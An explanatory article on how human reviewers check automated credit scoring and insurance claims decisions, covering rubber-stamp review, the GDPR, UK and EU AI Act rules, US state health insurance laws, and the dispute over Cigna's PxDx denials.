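# Human review of automated credit and insurance claims decisions

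## How a credit or claims decision passes from a model to a person

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a model's recommendation about a customer. Within consumer finance, this practice is most familiar from lending and insurance. Lenders use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and insurers use them to sort claims into those to pay at once and those to question. "Model" here covers anything from a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand to a program that learns patterns from millions of past cases. A law, a contract or company policy may require an employee to look at the recommendation before it takes effect, or afterwards if the customer objects.

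The arrangement assumes that the employee will notice when the model is wrong and do something about it. How likely that is depends a good deal on the stage at which she reviews the decision and on what she is given to review.

### A loan application

The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) describes how credit card applications are processed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, wrote it for its examiners. The manual is a good guide to the mechanics, but it still contains chapters dated March 2007, so it is a poor guide to current software.

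The bank starts with data from the application form, the applicant's credit report and its own records. To build a scorecard, a modeller takes a sample of past accounts and looks for the characteristics that separate good ones from bad. The FDIC (2024) gives the usual minimum sample as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Typical predictors include past repayment, current debt and time with the same employer. The scorecard assigns points to each answer and adds them up to produce a score.

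The bank never learned whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the modeller has to guess, using a procedure that lenders call reject inference. Anyone who later tries to check the system's decisions lacks the same information. If the bank wrongly turns someone down, its loan records contain neither a repayment nor a default for that person, so nothing in them shows the mistake.

A score of this kind only ranks people. To turn it into a predicted default risk, the bank checks how often past borrowers at each score defaulted, which is called calibration. It can then choose a cut-off, the score below which it will not lend. The FDIC describes the choice as a balance between the revenue from approving more applicants and the losses from the extra bad accounts. As a hypothetical example, if a customer who repays brings in $100 and one who defaults costs $900, the bank breaks even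 at the default probability *p* for which 100(1 − *p*) = 900*p*, which is 10%. Real banks also count marketing and service costs, and they move the cut-off when they want to grow or reduce losses.

Some banks let the system approve applicants who score far above the cut-off and decline those far below it, without anyone reading the file. Some also send applications within a set band of scores to an analyst for what bankers call judgmental review. It makes sense to put that band around the cut-off, where the predicted profit is close to zero and one more fact about the applicant can change the decision.

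An analyst can also override the model by making a decision that differs from its recommendation. In a low-side override, the analyst approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, perhaps because the bankruptcy on her credit report belongs to another person with the same name. In a high-side override, the analyst declines an applicant whose score met the cut-off, which the FDIC says generally happens when damaging information comes to light. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says frequent overrides may mean that the scoring system does not fit the lender's own policies, and warns that inconsistent overrides can lead to unlawful discrimination.

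Business lending can involve a person in every case. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US commercial bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard produced a preliminary rating on a scale from 1 (low risk) to 15, and a manager then set the final rating, which the bank used in its lending decision. The manager could draw on soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as the quality of a firm's leadership. Managers changed ratings frequently, mostly for loans in the middle of the risk scale and more often towards higher risk, in some cases from 7 to 13.

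At that bank, the manager who set the rating was not the loan officer who had found the customer. The bank assessed managers on the risk they took on and loan officers on the number of deals. Managers could also revise a firm's balance-sheet figures before the scorecard ran, so the "automatic" rating involved human judgment too, at a step that the researchers' data did not capture.

### A health claim

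Health insurers can check care before the patient receives it (prior authorization), during treatment (concurrent review) or afterwards (retrospective review). A check of medical necessity is usually called utilization review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health policy organisation, notes that insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals. Newer systems also learn from past claims and predict what the insurer would decide.

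Suppose a surgeon proposes a hip replacement. The surgeon's office sends the insurer a diagnosis code, a procedure code and pages from the patient's medical record. Software can compare the two codes with a list of pairs that the insurer accepts. If hip arthritis and hip replacement are a listed pair, and the policy is in force, the request may go through with no person involved. If the submitted codes are not a listed pair, a person has to work out why. A clerk may have typed the wrong code, or the patient may not need the operation.

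A request that fails the match commonly goes to a nurse, who compares the record with the insurer's written criteria and can approve it. If the nurse cannot approve it, the request goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer and has the authority to deny it. Companies described several versions of this routing to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators. In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, one insurer reports a model meant only to approve requests or send them to ordinary human review. Another has a tool that extracts passages from scanned clinical documents, and a clinician must then review and edit those passages.

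After the operation, a model may again make a prediction, this time of how long the patient will need to stay in the facility, say 16 days, based on the records of similar patients. As day 16 approaches, a reviewer decides whether the insurer should keep paying. Because the prediction is based on other patients, if this patient had an infection on day 12, the reviewer has to find that in his record and give it more weight than the prediction.

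If the medical director decides against the patient, the insurer issues an adverse determination (a decision to deny, reduce or end coverage of care) and sends a letter. The patient can appeal to the insurer and, under the Affordable Care Act, ask for an external review by an entity independent of the plan.

A denial can go out without a person reviewing the claim. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large third-party administrator, a company that processes claims for employers' health plans. The department alleged that the company had denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each one. KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI, since a simple rule is enough to deny thousands of claims. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund for patients whose claims the company had improperly denied.

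### A claim for spoiled food

Property insurance offers a simpler example, in which a person signs off every payout. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims below AUD 500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. It uses seven software agents, programs that each carry out one task and pass on the result. A planning agent starts the sequence and a security agent oversees data handling. Others check the policy, look for a weather event that matches the claim, screen for fraud and calculate the amount. The seventh summarizes the other agents' decisions for a claims employee, who decides whether to pay. The company says payout decisions are "never automated" by design.

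The software takes less than five minutes to get from the customer's filing to this final review. Allianz does not report how long the employee's review takes or how many payouts she refuses, so it is hard to tell what her review adds. She also works from a summary, which may omit the detail that would have exposed a mistake. Allianz Australia (2026) describes the Australian launch as a pilot.

An Allianz executive calls having a human in the loop a core principle across all of the company's AI applications. However, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, its German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, while staff handled the cases about which the system was uncertain. This is consistent with the principle only if having staff handle the uncertain cases counts as having a human in the loop for the automated ones.

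### How many insurers and lenders use such systems

Press accounts often put the share of US health insurers that use AI at 84%. The figure comes from the NAIC survey, which 16 states sent out in October 2024. Of the 93 companies that took part, 78 used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health business. "Somewhere" includes marketing and fraud detection, so the headline number reveals little about coverage decisions. The answers on prior authorization are more useful. These come from the 76 companies that sell individual major medical policies:

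| Use of AI in prior authorization | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| To determine whether a service needs authorization | 26 | 7 |
| To review requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| To review requests for denial | 9 | 4 |

The survey's summary puts the share of companies that "use AI for denying prior authorizations" at 12%. That is an overstatement, because some of those nine companies were only planning or exploring such a system. Four of the 76 companies, about 5%, had one in production. The responses are also inconsistent. 29 insurers reported approval models in production for individual policies alone, but only 18 reported any prior authorization model in production in a separate question about whole areas of operation.

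NAIC also asked what percentage of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention, excluding generalized linear models (a standard family of statistical formulas). Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero, but 14 of those had put all of their algorithms under "other", and some companies explained that they did not use AI for decisions. The percentage was also of algorithms, not claims, so a company with one fully automated algorithm among twenty could be running most of its claims through that one.

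*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 92% of companies in health insurance, 88% in private car insurance, 70% in home insurance and 58% in life insurance use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it. The health survey counted generalized linear models as AI, unlike the car and home surveys, which may explain some of the difference.

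The evidence on lending shows automation increasing but gives no comparable percentage. In 2007, the FDIC manual already described automated underwriting as increasingly popular and manual underwriting as less popular than before. Harding and Vasconcelos found that managers' discretion at the bank they studied seemed to shrink over the following decade, which they attributed to either better scorecards or a greater reliance on automatic ratings. Any count would depend heavily on what qualifies as AI. NAIC excluded fixed scorecards from its definition, so a lender that refused thousands of people by scorecard alone would not count as using AI for those decisions.

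### Where the reviewer stands

The reviewers in these examples do their work at three different points, and they cannot all catch the same mistakes.

Some reviewers see a case before the company has decided anything. They include the analyst with a middle-band card application, the bank manager who sets a final rating, and the employee who signs a Nemo payout. They see both strong and weak cases, and can correct errors that help or hurt the customer.

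Some reviewers see only proposed denials. The medical director receives only the cases that the software and the nurse did not approve, and some lenders likewise have an employee recheck applications marked for refusal. Such a reviewer can correct a mistaken denial but never sees a mistaken approval. She also sees the proposed decision before she starts her review, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong.

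An appeal takes place after the denial has gone out, and the reviewer sees only the cases of customers who objected, not those of customers who gave up or never knew they could appeal. However, the appeal file may contain evidence the model never had, such as a new letter from a surgeon, and an external reviewer does not answer to the insurer.

A company can truthfully say that a person reviews every denial even if nobody reviews its approvals. This may be right for patients, but a bank loses money on loans it should have refused, and nobody checks those approvals.

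### What makes a review a rubber stamp

Strictly defined, human review is a rubber stamp when the reviewer's approval does not depend on the merits of the case, so wrong recommendations pass as easily as right ones. People tend to use the term more loosely, for a reviewer who clicks through files in seconds.

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects, and her false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that she changes. In a rubber-stamp review the two rates are equal. Both are zero if she approves everything, but they can also be equal at a higher level. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 5 of the wrong ones and 45 of the correct ones. Both rates are 5%, which is what she would expect to get by choosing 50 files at random. If a colleague overrides 45 of the wrong ones and 5 of the correct ones,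 her detection rate is 45% and her false override rate is about 0.6%. Counting overrides would not reveal this difference, because each reviewer made 50.

The time a reviewer spends is only a clue to whether the review is meaningful. A claims employee who sees an active policy, a confirmed storm and a modest claim for spoiled food may need only a few seconds to approve the payout properly, provided she would have stopped if no storm had been confirmed. A slow review can still be ineffective. A nurse might spend twenty minutes on a summary that omits the patient's infection, or read the full record but have no authority to depart from the predicted discharge date. That time would not help the patient, and it might help make the nurse a liability sink, a person who takes the blame for a system's errors without having had the power to prevent them.

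Nobody can weigh a long medical record in one second, so when a decision depends on that record, a one-second approval is strong evidence that the reviewer did not weigh it. One insurer told NAIC that it may use tools that monitor the timing of decisions to detect possible automation bias among staff who rely on AI. Such a tool can identify reviewers who decide too quickly to have read the file. The insurer would have to know which recommendations were wrong to identify reviewers who read the file but would have approved the recommendation regardless of what it said.

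## What the law asks of the human reviewer

None of the main laws on human review sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. European and British data protection law gives customers extra rights when a company makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. A growing number of US states allow only a qualified person to deny health care. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and use certain systems so that reviewers have a fair chance of noticing errors.

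### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example.

Companies can still automate such decisions in some circumstances. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a note by a UK law firm, lists the permitted grounds as contract, legal obligation and consent. The company must then put safeguards in place. For two of the three grounds, these explicitly include a chance to contest the decision with a human.

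Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms an incentive to add a token human review. Suppose a bank's system declines an application and a clerk presses a key to confirm it. If the key press counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses the right to contest the decision with someone who might read her file, which can leave her worse off than if there had been no review.

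In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that it just supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

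The Court was worried that the applicant would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA knew how it calculated the score but claimed that it made no decision, and the bank that made the decision generally could not explain the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. On facts like these, Article 22 still applies to the score even if a loan officer at the bank signs the decision.

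The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rate of agreement, an obvious measure, can mislead for the same reason as a count of overrides. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who corrects exactly those agrees with the model 99% of the time, and a regulator could easily conclude that she draws on it as strongly as a colleague who approves every recommendation.

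The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The decision need not be based "solely" on that processing, so borrowers can ask for an explanation and a review even if an employee took part. The directive has no equivalent right for insurance claims.

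Breaching Article 22 can lead to large fines. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority said human review must be effective and able to change the outcome.

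Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The case is also fairly easy, because the authority treated the decisions as fully automated. A bank whose employees open each file and nearly always agree with the score would be a harder case.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test has applied since 5 February 2026. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Credit scoring is a standard example. A minister can also specify by regulation which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

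Another part of the Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore fall outside that definition if an officer could have rejected the recommendation but never looked at it. A bank or insurer has to show that a person was involved in the decision, which requires more than an opportunity to intervene.

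The reform also made automated decisions easier to justify. In the UK, as Mills & Reeve explain, a company can now rely on its own legitimate interests, a ground not available in the EU. The company must tell customers about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention.

The rules are stricter for health data. An insurer that wants to settle a claim from medical records with no meaningful human involvement needs either the patient's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. A UK health insurer therefore risks more than a lender if its reviewers approve decisions without properly considering them, because the insurer may have had no right to make the decisions that way, while the lender would owe its customers safeguards.

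#### What counts as meaningful

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the regulator sets out five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
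- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering data does not count as involvement. The company should also record how the human was involved.

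Under these criteria, a single card issuer could easily make both kinds of decision. An analyst who reads the applications close to the cut-off, and has authority to approve or decline them, is probably meaningfully involved. If nobody reads the applications far below the cut-off, those refusals are solely automated. Of two people turned down on the same day, only the one whose application nobody read would be entitled to ask for human intervention.

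Human review on appeal cannot make up for a lack of human review when the decision was made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the company is making the decision, from human intervention, which a customer can request after a solely automated decision. In the ICO's example, a bank uses customer profiles to set credit limits, and these decisions lack meaningful human involvement because an employee looks at a case only when the customer objects.

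The ICO does not regard some automatic steps as "decisions". For example, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards is applying a rule that a person set in advance. A credit scorecard evaluates the applicant, so it would not be excluded on this ground. Insurance claims can be harder to classify because one claim may involve both kinds of step. Checking that a policy was in force on the day of a storm is much like applying the payment card rule, but scoring the same claim for fraud is not.

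The ICO's older page, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, stated that a solely automated decision must have "no human involvement". Under a literal reading, a person pressing a key would be enough to remove the customer's rights. The ICO maintains that it never read the law so narrowly. Its *Meaningful human involvement*, written about recruitment, says its guidance had long ruled out a token gesture or "rubber stamp" as human involvement.

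Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers should have the authority to override the system and be confident that they won't be penalised for it. The ICO also told companies to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. These reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated.

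The 2019 advice is in one respect more demanding than the five criteria of 2026, because it concerns what the reviewer actually does. Authority and training can be documented before she reviews any cases, and a reviewer with both may still approve everything. The advice also avoids the problem with agreement rates, since a reviewer who agrees 99% of the time can still satisfy it if she can show her reasoning.

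The 2026 guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer. On 30 September the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still refers to its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

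#### Evidence of uneven practice

The ICO bases its case for new guidance partly on evidence that companies supervise their systems in very different ways. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research on organisations that use AI. Of these, 84% said they checked the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether the checks found any errors. Much of the AI these organisations use also makes no decisions about individuals.

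The assessment reports that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. The survey behind these figures evidently used the term more loosely than the law does, since the legal definition covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. The number of UK credit decisions that fall under the new rules therefore remains unknown.

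Recruitment provides more direct evidence. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their hiring tools. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, many of them described the tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. Lenders and insurers have the same reason to call their tools decision support, since that label keeps their decisions outside the rules.

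### Denials that only a person may make

Under most US state health insurance laws, an insurer may not deny care on medical grounds unless a person makes the decision. The patient does not have to show that a decision lacked human involvement to be protected.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, became the best-known model. Under it, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the subject in 2025, and several more states followed in 2026.

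The wording differs considerably between states. One way to compare the laws is to ask whether each would allow a medical director to sign every denial the software proposes. Some laws combine several requirements, so the table shows one prominent requirement from each.

| Requirement | Examples | Does signing every proposed denial break it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Nebraska LB 77, Iowa HF 2635 | Perhaps not, if anything else entered into the decision |
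| A person must first review the medical record | Indiana HB 1271 (reduced payments only) | Not if she opened and read the record |
| AI may not replace or supersede the clinician | Maryland HB 820, Georgia SB 444 | Unclear, because she never disagrees with it |
| A clinician must decide after considering the individual patient | California SB 1120, Washington SB 5395 | Yes, if she did not consider the patient |
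| The reviewer must exercise independent medical judgment | Arizona HB 2175, Utah SB 319 | Yes |
| AI may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Texas SB 815 | Probably, but "make" is open to argument |

"Not the sole basis" is the weakest of these phrases. It limits what the software may do alone but doesn't specify how much the person must add. If an employee confirms that the patient's policy is active and then accepts the model's view of medical necessity, the insurer can argue that the denial had two bases. Iowa's legislature combined this phrase with a requirement that a qualified reviewer or a clinical peer make the denial, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A clinical peer is broadly a clinician with expertise in the treatment at issue.

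A duty to review is a little stronger, since it at least requires someone to look at the case. Indiana's law covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. According to Mondaq, which republishes commentary by law firms, an automated tool may not be the sole basis for downcoding on medical necessity unless a human employee or contractor has first reviewed the patient's record. As described there, the rule does not require the reviewer to be a doctor or to do anything in particular with what they read.

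Oklahoma's HB 3675 shows the same gap more clearly. As introduced, it would have barred AI from making the final decision without prior review by a "qualified human professional". Mondaq points out that it neither required this professional to exercise independent judgment nor prohibited her from relying on the AI's output. She could have agreed with the AI in every case she reviewed and still complied. National Law Review still listed the bill as pending on 2 July 2026, but it had probably lapsed by then, because Oklahoma's constitution requires the legislature to adjourn by the end of May and bills do not carry over to a new legislature after its second session.

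A requirement of "independent judgment" comes closest to prohibiting a rubber stamp. From January 2027, a person who makes an adverse determination in Utah on medical grounds must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on "recommendations from any other source". The rule isn't limited to AI recommendations, so a medical director who signs whatever a nurse recommends would also break it.

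It is less clear how a regulator would prove a breach. If the software was right to recommend a denial, a doctor would sign the same denial whether she used independent judgment or paid little attention, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as notes of her reasoning or a record of which pages she opened. A Pennsylvania bill would require the reviewer to exercise independent judgment and document her assessment, but legislators had set it aside as of May 2026.

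Washington's law, in force since June 2026, addresses enforcement through disclosure. Insurers must tell the patient the credentials and specialty of the provider who exercised clinical oversight of the denial. They must also report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials that were aided by AI. That figure will not show how often reviewers disagreed with the AI, which would be more informative about the reviewers.

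#### The case against these mandates

Florida considered a broader rule in HB 527, which died in the Rules Committee in March 2026. According to Mondaq, the bill would have allowed AI in claims processing only as an assistive technology and banned decisions to pay or deny a claim based solely on AI.

An insurer's best argument against requiring a person to approve payments as well as denials is that it slows payment. A policyholder with a small and obviously valid claim would have to wait for a reviewer, and the wait could be long after a hurricane. Allianz's German pet insurance business, which settled about half of its claims automatically in 2025, could not do so under such a rule. The argument is much weaker against the laws in California and Washington, which still allow software to approve care.

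Insurers can also object that a mandate adds cost without necessarily improving accuracy. A doctor may reject a correct recommendation, and two doctors may decide the same case differently. The insurer is responsible for a wrongful denial whether a person or software made it. The cost objection is serious if the reviewer approves recommendations without examining them, because the patient then waits longer for no benefit. That is a reason to write a better mandate, or perhaps to have none where nobody is prepared to check the reviewers.

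Federal law limits the reach of the state rules. Many large US employers pay their workers' health claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance laws. A worker in Washington may therefore have no right to the review that her neighbour gets, even if the same company handles both claims.

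State AI laws in general also face a political threat. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. A requirement that a doctor make medical decisions may be easier to defend than most AI laws, since states have long regulated both insurance and medical practice.

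### Reasons instead of review in US lending

US lending law has no general equivalent of these rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must notify her and either give the specific main reasons or tell her how to obtain them. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires a person to review the application before or after the refusal. Lenders that have staff recheck denials for unequal treatment generally do so as part of their own fair-lending controls.

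A statement of reasons can partly substitute for a human reviewer. If a rejection letter cites a bankruptcy that belongs to another person with the same name, the applicant can spot the mistake faster than a bank employee could. Reasons are less helpful when the data are correct but the model's assessment of them is wrong. An applicant who learns that her income is "too irregular" may know that her business is sound, but the law gives her no right to explain this to someone with authority to change the decision.

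Colorado's 2024 AI act (SB 24-205), as first enacted, covered both lending and insurance and gave people an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review "if technically feasible". It did not say what the reviewer had to examine. Legislators later postponed the act's start from February 2026.

### Article 14 and the design of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

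Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but it requires little of the provider, who must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias. A warning on the screen and a page in the manual might be enough. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still rely too heavily on the system, especially when approving hundreds of files a day. Article 14 also does not require a person to review each credit decision. A bank could comply with it and still refuse applicants automatically, in which case Article 22 of the GDPR would apply.

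The list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not include credit ratings of companies or the pricing of car and home insurance.

Claims handling by private insurers is not on the list either. An insurer's model for setting a customer's health premium is high-risk, but a model that recommends refusing to pay for her operation generally is not, even though the refusal may well be more serious for her. She would have to rely on Article 22 and show that no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

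The duties for these high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, deferred them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 14 does not require the developer of a credit model sold to an EU bank to design it so that people can oversee it.

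## Review times alleged in health insurance lawsuits

Since 2023, patients have sued three large US health insurers, alleging that software decided to deny their claims and doctors only signed the denials. The case against Cigna involves the industry's best-known measurement of human review, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, which journalists took from internal company records. Cigna says the number is inaccurate, and no court has ruled on the dispute yet.

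### How PxDx handles a claim

Cigna uses PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain low-cost tests and treatments. Like other code-matching software, it compares the procedure and diagnosis on the bill with a list of accepted pairs. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director as a proposed denial. The patient has already had the test or treatment by then, so the dispute is about who pays.

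In a March 2023 investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, former Cigna employees said that medical directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, said the reason for it was the cost of the usual review. Former executives said that this review, by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. It was often cheaper for Cigna to pay for a minor test than to refuse it.

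A 2014 internal presentation that ProPublica obtained shows that Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. If an ordinary denial cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost money by refusing these claims that way, so the saving depended on a very quick review.

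A quick review can miss a doctor's reason for ordering a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. If the first medical director saw only billing codes, she had little chance of learning why his doctor suspected a deficiency.

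### Where the 1.2 seconds come from

According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours. A full-time employee works about 340 hours in two months, so one doctor could have signed all of these denials in less than a third of her working time.

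Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month and 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. Over two months, one colleague denied more than 80,000 claims and another more than 63,000. If all these figures cover the same period, three doctors signed most of the 300,000 denials.

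These counts are evidence of fast review even if the 1.2-second average is wrong. If the director with 60,000 denials spent eight hours a day on them for 21 days that month, she had 168 hours, or about 10 seconds per claim. She probably had other duties, and so less time. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecard figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

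| Basis | Seconds per claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A former doctor's description of signing 50 at once | 0.2 | Anonymous interview |
| Average over two months of 2022 | 1.2 | Internal document |
| 60,000 denials in a month of full-time work | About 10 at most | Calculation from an internal document |

When doctors sign claims in batches, very different reviews can produce the same average time per claim. A medical director who submits 50 denials after one minute averages 1.2 seconds per claim, whether she glanced at all 50 or spent the whole minute on one. She would also average 1.2 seconds if she studied one file in every hundred for two minutes and signed the other 99 unread. Doctors working this way would study only 3,000 of 300,000 claims.

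The average could also understate the time doctors spent reviewing claims. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured it. If Cigna counted only the time a doctor spent submitting a batch, the average would exclude any reading she did beforehand.

Signing in batches can be reasonable when the claims are alike. If 40 of 50 bills show the same test with the same unlisted diagnosis, and nothing else about the patients matters, one careful judgment can settle all 40. But a director who does not open the files cannot know whether anything else matters. One patient's doctor, for example, may have had a good reason for the test that the codes do not show.

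### Cigna's account

Cigna rejects both the number and the description of its doctors' work. Before publication, it told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that had sped up payments to physicians.

According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to it. The company says PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. More than 200 diagnosis codes lead to automatic payment for vitamin D tests. A physician whose claim is denied can appeal or resubmit it with an updated code, and physicians in Cigna's network should not bill patients for the unpaid amount.

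These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were at most 6% of the claims subject to PxDx, the system processed at least 5 million claims in two months. If they were also less than 1% of all claims, Cigna handled more than 30 million in total, which is plausible for a company that reported 18 million members. Cigna and its critics are therefore mostly describing different parts of the process. The 94% is the share of claims that software paid without a doctor, while the complaint about rubber-stamping concerns the rest.

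The claim that PxDx speeds up payment may well be true of tests that staff used to check by hand, but it is hard to apply to the nerve test, which Cigna was already paying for in every case without review. A former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx raised the same objection with ProPublica about the whole system.

After the article appeared, Cigna gave ProPublica four examples of what it considered mischaracterisations or omissions. According to ProPublica, they were about whether the denials were denials of care, whether doctors had incentives to deny claims, who kept the savings, and whether PxDx covered all claims. None was about the time spent on each claim.

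In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second allegation inaccurate and said it would not support the plaintiffs' claims even if it were true. They gave no alternative figure. They said a medical director looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the denial if she agreed that the service was unnecessary.

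Even on this account, the director largely repeats a comparison that the software has already made, using the same codes and policy. She could notice an error in the list, or perhaps an obviously mistyped code, but she could not identify a patient whose reason for the test appears only in his medical record, however long she looked. Cigna's lawyers say its directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence of medical necessity, but the company expected only 5% of people to appeal, according to an internal document that ProPublica saw.

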